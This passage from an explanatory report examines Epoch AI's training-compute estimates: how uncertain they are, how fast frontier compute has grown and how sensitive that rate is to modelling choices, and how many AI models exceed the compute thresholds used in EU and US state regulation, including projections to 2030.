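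Epoch AI still lists its old figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although its study of OpenAI's spending implies a higher one. The study assumed that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40% utilization, those ranges imply 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about two to nine times the listed figure. The extremes are unlikely because each requires both the number of chips and the duration to be at the end of their ranges. Staff estimated the cost from the cluster and the length of the run because they had better evidence about those than about FLOP. The listed figure would be accurate enough for a Likely rating, but probably not for a Confident one.

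Other changes added missing estimates. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) presented a list of 81 models but had no compute estimates for Claude 3 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it described as probably among the largest models ever trained. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP now includes Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 each, both inferred from benchmark scores. Any analysis from that spring therefore left out two of the biggest models of the year. The estimate for GPT-4, by contrast, has changed little. Rahman and colleagues described Falcon-180B, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, as using roughly a fifth of GPT-4's compute, which implies about 1.9 × 10^25 for GPT-4, close to today's 2.1 × 10^25.

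Articles based on the database can also retain errors unrelated to the estimates. In the same article, Rahman and colleagues report in one place that 11 models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and in another that only two did. Two looks right, since they name Google's Meena and GPT-3 as the models that passed the threshold that year, and adding the two AlphaGo systems from 2017 brings the cumulative total only to four.

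### Making a result reproducible

Epoch AI recommends loading the data into a script from the file's web address, but it overwrites that file daily, so the same script can give different results a month apart. A researcher who wants others to be able to repeat the work should save the file on the day of the analysis and publish that copy with the results, which the licence allows. The date of download matters more than the date of the latest model in the file, because staff also revise old records. The documentation pages are worth saving too, since the rules they describe may change without a changelog entry.

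Calculating the frontier set from the compute and date columns, and stating whether the cut-off is five or ten, is safer than relying on Epoch AI's label. A paper that uses the notable models should also give the criteria in force at the time.

Researchers can also use the confidence ratings in statistical analysis. Sevilla and colleagues allowed the same factor of 2 for error in every estimate in 2022. A researcher could instead draw the errors from a normal distribution on a log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.30 orders of magnitude for Confident records, 0.61 for Likely and 0.91 for Speculative. This still treats errors as independent, which they aren't when one estimate depends on another, as Inflection-2.5's does on GPT-4's. It makes sense to move such linked estimates together.

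Saved copies also substitute for the missing revision history. Model names in the database are supposed to be unique, so matching two dated copies by name shows which compute figures changed between them, and comparing the notes fields may show why.

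## How fast is training compute growing, and how much does the answer depend on choices?

Most of Epoch AI's published growth rates for training compute are between 4x and 5x per year. Other reasonable choices about which models to include and when to start counting give rates from about 3x to about 10x. The best place to see why is Epoch AI's main study of the question, from May 2024, in which staff fitted the same data in many ways.

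| Sample | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models (top ten by compute at release) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, after a break in the trend | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
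| Top ten language models, after a break | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |

The intervals are nominally 90%, although Epoch AI labels the last one 80% in its summary of results.

### Which models, and from when

The trend line for notable models runs through the middle of a very wide range of training compute. GPT-4 and PeptideBERT, a small biology model, both count as notable models of 2023, but GPT-4 used more than 400 million times as much compute. The frontier line follows the top of that range. From 2010 to June 2020, training compute grew by a factor of 6.9 a year for frontier models and 3.2 for notable models. Adding the next four years lowers the frontier rate to 5.3 and raises the notable rate to 4.1, bringing the two closer together.

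The number of models counted as the frontier matters much less. Epoch AI repeated the fit with every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty, and the growth rate stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. So it makes almost no difference to the long-run rate that some of its pages define the frontier as five models and others as ten.

The high figure for language models comes mostly from their low starting point. Epoch AI started this series with the Transformer in June 2017 because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier notable language models. Most language models of that time were far smaller than the largest image and game-playing systems, and they grew quickly until they caught up with the overall frontier around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. The rate of 9.5 times a year describes that catch-up well, but not the growth since then.

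Growth estimates are less certain when the sample is narrower. For the largest models of individual companies, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 5.3 times a year at OpenAI (interval 2.5 to 10.2), 4.9 at Google DeepMind (3.8 to 6.1) and 7.1 at Meta (4.8 to 10.1). For the flagship GPT models alone, the estimate was 10.9 times a year, with an interval of 4 to 63 because there were only five models. GPT-5, released later, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which would break the pattern of growth.

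### Did growth slow down around 2018?

A single straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that the growth rate never changed. Epoch AI compared it with three alternatives:

- a line with a kink, where the growth rate changes on some date
- a line with a jump, where the level of compute can also shift on that date
- hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate itself keeps rising

A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well, so staff needed a way to penalise flexibility. They mainly used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

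BIC = *k* × ln(*n*) − 2 × ln(*L*)

Here *k* is the number of adjustable values in the curve, *n* is the number of models, and *L* measures how probable the data are if the curve is right. Lower scores are better. With the study's 333 notable models, each extra adjustable value adds about 5.8 points, so a kink lowers the score only if the better fit removes more points than the kink's extra values add. As a second test, the study cross-validated each curve, fitting it to nine tenths of the models and measuring its error in predicting the rest.

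For notable models, neither test clearly favoured an alternative to the straight line. The kinked fit suggested that growth sped up to 5.5 times a year after late 2018, but the interval ran from 3.9 to 107,494. The upper end is implausibly high, probably because the best break in some bootstrap samples fell near the end of the data, where only a handful of models determined the slope. Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration.

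The frontier models gave a clearer result. Without DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the BIC was lower, and so better, for the kinked line (201.5) than for the straight line (222.4). A line with a kink or a jump beat the straight one in every bootstrap sample. But cross-validation error fell only from 0.53 to 0.51, so allowing for a slowdown hardly improved predictions. The BIC may also exaggerate the kinked line's advantage, because it treats the models as independent, although one very large model raises the compute that later models need to enter the top ten.

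#### The AlphaGo exclusion

Epoch AI left out the two AlphaGo systems because most of their compute went on simulating games to generate training data, which made them unlike most modern models. They were also so large that they steepened the trend before 2018 and flattened it afterwards. The growth rate after the break depends on this choice and on whether the line can jump:

| | Line with a kink | Line with a jump |
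|---|---|---|
| Both AlphaGo systems included | 3.3 times a year (2.8 to 4.1) | 4.4 (3.7 to 5.3) |
| Both excluded | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) | 4.8 (3.8 to 6.0) |

The study's main text gives 3.3 as the best fit with the AlphaGo systems included. But a line with a jump fits those data better by the study's own scores (195 against 201), and a footnote calls it the preferred model. The estimate therefore drops to 3.3 only if the AlphaGo systems are included and the line is not allowed to jump.

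In a later version of its data, Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20. OpenAI's 2018 figure for AlphaGo Zero works out to about 1.6 × 10^23, roughly 250 times more, possibly because Epoch AI no longer counts the simulated games. At the new values, the two systems rank only fifth and tenth among the notable models released up to then, so including them would probably now make little difference to the growth estimate.

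#### Lohn's result

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had already found a slowdown in Epoch AI's data. He kept only models with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder and compared the fit of a straight line with that of a kinked one. The kinked line, which bends around 2017, fit better by 32 BIC points, and he counts a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

This rule is more sensitive to outliers than a top-ten rule. If AlphaGo Zero held the record at roughly OpenAI's figure, a later model needed about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to count, which would have excluded GPT-2. Epoch AI's analysis supports Lohn's claim that there was a slowdown, since it found one using a different rule and without the AlphaGo systems.

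Lohn's explanation is more doubtful. He thought that diminishing returns were making companies reluctant to spend more. He calculated that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would only lift a model's success rate on programming problems from about 65% to 75%. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest known training run grew 24-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, or 3.9-fold a year. That is slower than in the 2010s, as Lohn predicted, but it does not suggest that companies were reluctant to spend more.

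Epoch AI tentatively suggests a different cause. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the computers available, so developers could scale up quickly on existing hardware. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to get.

### Checking the rate against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

To test its range of 4 to 5 times a year, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and projected forward to two later models:

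| Model | Projection at 4 times a year | Projection at 5 times a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

Both estimates fall inside the projected range, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI and Google never published these numbers. If the GPT-4 estimate is off by a factor of two in either direction, growth since GPT-3 could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.8 times a year. Epoch AI's earlier figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, about 9 × 10^25, would imply growth of 5.0 times a year instead of 4.2.

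The growth rate also depends on the starting point. Growth to GPT-4 comes to 4.5 times a year from GPT-3, but 5.4 times a year from Google's Meena, four months earlier. The rate from GPT-3 is lower because GPT-3 used nearly three times the compute of the previous record.

The test is also partly circular, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 were both in the data behind the 4 to 5 range. Epoch AI therefore repeated it using only data available before GPT-3. Those data gave growth rates of 3.2 times per year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models, which would have predicted between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 is inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

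Grok 4 is a fairer test of the trend because xAI released it more than a year after the study. Projecting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 4 to 5 times a year gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025. The estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, falls within that range, but it is only an informed guess.

### Later figures

Epoch AI has since refitted the notable-model trend to 428 models, the newest from September 2025. The headline gives growth of 4.4 times a year, while the results table on the same page gives 4.7, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The headline figure is probably left over from an earlier version, and it lies within the new interval. Release date explains 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so there is still a lot of scatter around the trend line.

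On its dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the top five language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. That trend amounts to about 10,000-fold growth in total. Comparing only the record holders, GPT-3 and Grok 4, gives a factor of 4.2 per year, near the bottom of the interval.

The 2026 figure does not differ clearly from the 2024 one. Both studies estimate that training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and the intervals overlap heavily. The figures of 4.1, 4.4, 4.7 and 5 that appear in different articles usually come from different samples, so the differences between them don't show that growth has been accelerating.

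Defining the frontier by the best models, rather than those trained with the most compute, would give a much lower growth rate. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times its training compute. Tripling over two and a half years would be growth of about 1.6 times a year. The rate of 5 times a year therefore describes the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best models.

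### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

By the hardware formula, leaving utilization aside, the growth rate of training compute is the product of three others. Epoch AI estimated each of them for frontier models from 2018 on:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | about a third |
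| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | about a quarter |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The product of the three rates is 3.6, but compute grew 4.2 times a year in the same sample. The two differ because many records have a figure for one factor but not another. When staff used only models with all three figures, they got 4.3.

Utilization may have added a little to the growth, rising by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI left it out of the split because only 22 models had a figure. The split changes somewhat with the sample. In the top-five sample, using more chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 a year.

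Growth in the length of runs cannot go on for long. A developer with a fixed release date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor *g* each year, a run of *T* years is worth about:

effective compute ∝ *T* × *g*^(−*T*)

This is largest when *T* = 1 / ln(*g*). Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and chips' value for money by a factor of 1.35, so *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The length of frontier language model runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

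If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, which would mean building clusters faster or spreading one run across several sites. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best run length further, since developers would gain more by waiting to start.

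### Chinese and other models

Using data from January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the leading Chinese language models had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 for models from elsewhere. The study covered the language models among each group's ten largest models at each date, which came to 49 Chinese models and 60 others. At these rates, the Chinese models fall further behind by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

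The size of the gap depends on how staff chose between curves. They normally picked the curve with the lowest BIC score. When two scores were within 2 points, they took the curve with the lower cross-validation error, or the simpler curve if the errors were within 5%. Using the lowest BIC score alone would have given compute growth of 3.5 times a year for Chinese models and 4.3 times for the rest, so the gap would widen by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Chinese models would also have been about a year and a half behind the trend elsewhere instead of two years. Using only the largest model in each group gives growth of 3.1 and 4.2 times a year. Chinese compute grows more slowly in all these versions, but the data aren't enough to determine by how much.

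Later releases follow the same pattern. Epoch AI's notable-model data run to September 2025, and the Chinese model with the most training compute is still Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus, from August 2024, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 14 times as much. Epoch AI made a special effort to find Chinese models, but its staff find it harder to search Chinese documents and websites, and missing a large model would make growth look slower. Epoch AI thinks this problem is small near the frontier.

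### How selection can bend a slope

Omissions tilt a trend line only when the kind of model that goes missing changes over time, and in Epoch AI's data it does.

**Small recent models are underrepresented** because new papers have few citations and Epoch AI adds minor models later than major ones. Epoch AI's data includes nine notable models from 2022 and six from 2023 that used less than 10^20 FLOP, but none from 2024 or 2025. Researchers probably haven't stopped making small models that matter, so this gap makes training compute for notable models appear to grow faster than it does.

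The cost test for notability, which the 2024 study did not have, mostly adds recent models with a lot of compute, because few models before 2020 cost $1 million to train. That might explain part of the rise in estimated growth from 4.1 to 4.7 times a year, although the newer fit also covers another 16 months.

English-language papers are easier to find, which biases the data towards models from American and British institutions throughout the period. If Epoch's staff have become better at finding Chinese models, as they intended, they will have added recent models that are mostly smaller than the leading American ones. That would slightly flatten the trend for notable models but would not affect the overall frontier.

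Closed models have no training compute estimates, which makes frontier growth look slower if secrecy is increasing. The gaps are already large. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the Claude 4 models are absent from the notable-model data, and the only 2025 Google model in it is a weather forecaster.

These effects push in different directions, and nobody has measured their combined size. The trend for notable models is probably a little too steep at its recent end. The trend for frontier models is more likely to be biased downwards, at least since early 2025, but a single very large estimate, such as the one for Grok 4, can hide this bias.

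### Would a slowdown show?

A recent slowdown would be very hard to detect in the compute estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4 times a year between February 2022 and May 2024, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, too wide to distinguish slow growth from a tenfold annual increase.

Frontier models scatter less, but the method for finding breaks in the trend can miss recent ones, because Epoch staff don't allow a break with fewer than ten models on either side. A slowdown that began in mid-2025 could not appear in the analysis until ten later models had made the top ten and had compute estimates.

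The estimates are also too rough to reveal a recent slowdown. If frontier growth had halved from 5 to 2.5 times a year just after Grok 4, the largest run by December 2026 would be about 2.7 times smaller than the old trend predicts. That gap is within the error that Epoch AI allows even for its most confident ratings. Recent estimates are also scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes, in a footnote to the growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year, that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Any claim that the trend continued through 2026 is therefore mostly extrapolation.

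The growth of the resources behind training is easier to observe. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, while the computing power of newly sold chips was growing by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Training compute can grow faster than all of these for a while if developers use a larger share of their chips for training or train for longer, but not indefinitely.

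In September 2025, Epoch AI staff estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing capacity adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it, because the developer has to wait for data centres, then power plants, then chip factories. Investors also want to see returns before paying for the next step. Capacity should therefore grow more slowly as it gets larger, but Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years by using a larger share of that capacity.

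Epoch AI later identified another limit, the supply of AI chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the working chips at the end of that year. If their share grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

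## How many models exceed the compute thresholds used in regulation?

Several laws apply to AI models based on the compute used to train them. Because training compute keeps growing, a fixed threshold covers more models every year, and regulators need to know how many to expect. Epoch AI's data are the main public source for such counts. In late November 2026, its database flagged 521 models as possibly above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, none newer than May 2025, and only three models have an Epoch AI estimate above 10^26.

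### The rules

| Threshold | Where | What it triggers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Union | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union | Also safety testing, risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California | Transparency reports, safety frameworks and incident reports | January 2026 |
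| 10^26 FLOP | New York and Illinois | Similar duties, plus yearly outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | January 2027 |

The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rule of thumb for recognising a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, according to the *General FAQ* on its guidelines. The model must also generate text, speech, images or video. The draft guidelines had set the figure at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the EU AI Act itself. The Commission presumes that a model above it matches the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society.

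Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions.

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded. California, New York and Illinois then adopted it. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to KPMG, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date in New York and Illinois. There is no federal equivalent. A more recent Trump order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to define them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes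 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Congress had not passed a comprehensive law by September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The state thresholds may not last, because a draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would override state laws for three years.

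### The counts so far

| Date | Above 10^23 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 54 (notable models only) | 4 | 0 |
| Mid-2024 | 81 (in April) | A handful | 0 |
| End of 2024 | | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | | About 30 | 2 |
| May 2025 | At least 324 | 33 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Up to 521 | 34, with no full search since about May 2025 | 3 |

Most of the figures for 2023 to April 2025 come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast based on Epoch AI's data. The rest come from Epoch AI's own pages. The last row adds Grok 4, which is the largest training run known to Epoch AI but is still missing from the list of 33.

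Counts for past dates change as staff find more models or estimate their compute. Epoch AI knew of only a handful of models above 10^25 in mid-2024, but 13 of the language models now on its list had come out by the end of that June. Revisions can also lower a count. An earlier count had two models above 10^26 in April 2025, but on current estimates only Grok 3 was. The other may have been GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI now puts at 6.4 × 10^25. The second model above 10^26 is now Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, though its estimated range extends down to 5 × 10^25.

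Epoch AI staff built the list by reviewing recent releases from seven companies with enough chips for large runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. They also looked for high scorers on benchmarks and public leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models, and checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A language model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Staff found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models above the threshold.

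They also found 22 models that were probably below 10^25 but that they could not confidently rule out. The evidence in mid-2025 was therefore consistent with roughly 33 to 55 models above the threshold, before allowing for errors among the 33.

### Why the count depends on the list

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models were likely above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Of those, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a specific compute estimate. A chart of those 84 would have shown about a quarter of the total.

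The gap is large because the largest training run by then had used thousands of times more than 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with about 10^23 FLOP rarely sets a record or attracts a million users, and it may take years to collect enough citations to count as notable. The choice of list matters much less near the frontier, because a very large model usually counts as notable immediately through its cost or performance.

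The newest figure, 521, includes models that were or may have been above 10^23, so it is a looser count than the 324 from May 2025. The increase probably reflects a mix of new models, better coverage and different wording, so a growth rate calculated from the two figures would be misleading.

The total also depends on whether versions of the same model are counted separately. For its projections, Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. Its list of 33 models follows a similar rule and leaves out variants of Llama 3.1 405B. But the list has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the projection rule would count all three as one model.

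### Models close to the line

A model's estimate can be on one side of a threshold and its true compute on the other. The confidence ratings make it possible to calculate how likely this is. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that a model is truly above a threshold *T* is:

P = Φ(log10(estimate / *T*) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in orders of magnitude. For a Confident rating, σ is 0.30. This is half an order of magnitude divided by 1.645, because a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

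A model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP is at twice the European threshold of 10^25. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30, which is about one standard deviation for an estimate rated Confident, so the probability that the model exceeds the threshold is 84%. The table repeats the calculation for the other ratings and for a model estimated at half the threshold. The last column gives the estimate needed for 95% certainty that a model exceeds the threshold.

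| Rating | σ | Estimate of 2 × 10^25 | Estimate of 5 × 10^24 | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.30 | 84% | 16% | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 69% | 31% | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 63% | 37% | 3.2 × 10^26 |

A model with a Speculative estimate of twice the 10^25 FLOP threshold is therefore only slightly more likely than not to exceed it. Nine of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list are at or below 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Inflection-2's developer reported 10^25 FLOP, which meets Epoch AI's criterion of "at least 10^25" but not the AI Act's, which requires more than 10^25.

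The percentages are probably a bit too high. Developers train many more models just below 10^25 than well above it, so an estimate slightly over the threshold is more likely to be an overestimate of a smaller model than an underestimate of a larger one. But Epoch's staff sometimes know more than the rating implies, as with the reports about GPT-4's chips.

The total is more reliable than the list of individual models, because models wrongly included partly offset models wrongly left out. The total is therefore useful to a regulator planning how many staff to hire, but not to someone who wants to know whether a particular company has to comply.

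### Epoch AI's projection

In May 2025 Epoch AI's staff projected how many notable models would exceed various thresholds up to 2030. They worked in four steps:

1. **Project the largest training run in each year.** They multiplied the cost of the largest cluster by the computing speed that a dollar buys and by the length of the run. Runs start at 100 days and lengthen by about 13% a year.
2. **Spread other models below it.** They took the sizes of notable models from 2010 to 2024, as fractions of the largest run, and adjusted the shape to fit a projected number of models within a factor of ten of the top.
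3. **Project the number of notable models a year.** In the median scenario it grows by 18% annually.
4. **Draw that many models at random** from the distribution and count those above each threshold.

They varied three of the inputs to create three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
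| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Notable models a year, 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The conservative scenario assumes that companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop spending more, perhaps because AI progress disappoints. The aggressive one assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

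Epoch AI staff added up the electricity that all the projected runs would need and found the totals for 2030 implausibly high, so they lowered the cost of the largest cluster. The median figure had been about $300 billion, a third more than they could justify. They halved the aggressive figure, which had been about $2 trillion. The median scenario now needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, roughly half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts.

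The cut seems to have left the median scenario inconsistent. Epoch AI describes the scenario as continuing a trend in which training compute grows 4.6 times a year and spending about 3 times. But spending in the scenario rises from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion five years later, growth of only 2.3 times a year. With the assumed gains in hardware and run length, compute would grow about 3.4 times a year, so the median scenario probably includes a slowdown.

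The projected number of models above 10^26 FLOP over the next few years depends mostly on how many developers are close to the largest training run, because in 2025 only models near the frontier could exceed that threshold. In the scenarios for 2030, 10^26 FLOP is well below the frontier, so the total number of models and the spread of their training compute matter more. Using the spread from an unusual year can change the projected number by up to a factor of two.

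Epoch AI tested a simplified version of the method on past data. When fitted to data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of 5 models across four thresholds. The average error was 8.5 models when it was fitted to data up to 2019. Those errors are reasonable for totals in the hundreds, but an error of five is large when only a few models exceed a threshold, as with 10^26 in 2025.

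### Kumar and Manning's projection

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published their forecast a month earlier. Instead of starting from the largest run, they started from all the compute available for AI and divided it up:

1. **Total compute** for AI grows about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of an outside forecast of 3.4 and the 6.3 that they measured in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. They gave the lower number three times the weight and acknowledged that this was a judgement.
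2. **Training released models** takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other work.
3. **The largest run** takes between 5% and 50% of the training share.
4. **Models within a factor of ten of the largest run** get about 90% of the training compute, models 10 to 100 times smaller get about 9%, and so on. This matches the pattern from 2017 to 2023.
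5. **Random models fill each size group** until its compute runs out.

They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and reported the median with a 90% interval:

| Models in total by the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
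| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

They also counted new models within a factor of ten of the largest run. The median stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with intervals from about 6 to 35. It is stable because the method shares out compute in proportion to the largest run, so growth in total compute makes the models near the top larger but not more numerous. A threshold that moves with the frontier would therefore give regulators a steadier workload, but a model would drop out of the rules as the frontier advanced, even if its risks stayed the same.

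Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% intervals. This was a weak test, because they had fitted the model to the same years and some intervals were very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10^23 by the end of 2023. The actual number of models near the frontier also varied more than the steady median suggests, with 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

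The two projections are close for the end of 2026, with about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's median and 24 in Kumar and Manning's. For the end of 2027, they are about 80 and 47. The gap widens partly because Kumar and Manning expected developers to shift compute from training to other uses.

### What has happened since

Far fewer models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP than either group expected. For the start of 2026, Epoch AI's median forecast was about 10 and Kumar and Manning's was 7. Three models had a published estimate above the threshold, at the very bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval. By early December 2026 the known total was still three, compared with median forecasts of 24 and about 30. No known model had exceeded 10^27 FLOP, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval.

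Secrecy accounts for some of the shortfall, since Epoch AI has no training compute estimates for the leading models of late 2026, and several of them could be above 10^26 FLOP.

But there also seem to have been fewer very large runs than the trend implied. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, and according to Sam McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, attributes this to the big companies putting a lot of their compute into experiments and more efficient training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before committing to a long and expensive run. Grok 4, pretrained on more data than any earlier model, was not clearly better than smaller rivals.

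Five American companies have most of the computing power for such runs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). To reach 12 models, the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for 2026, they would need nine more than the three known, or about two each, which is plausible. To reach 30, they would need more than five each, which is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's remark. The true number is probably closer to Epoch AI's conservative scenario of about 10 than to either median.

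The forecast for 10^25 has probably held up better, but nobody can check it properly. The count of 34 known models is already within Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025, even though Epoch AI had not finished searching for that year's models. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million, so dozens of companies can afford one. More efficient training, however, reduces the number of models that use that much compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pretraining took at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, is almost exactly at the threshold.

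The growth rate on Epoch AI's dashboard is 5x per year, slightly higher than the 4.6x in its projection. But the 5x rate covers the whole period since 2020, and the small number of known runs above 10^26 is one reason to doubt that it still holds.

### Why a dataset count is not a legal count

Even a complete and accurate version of Epoch AI's list would not show which models the laws cover.

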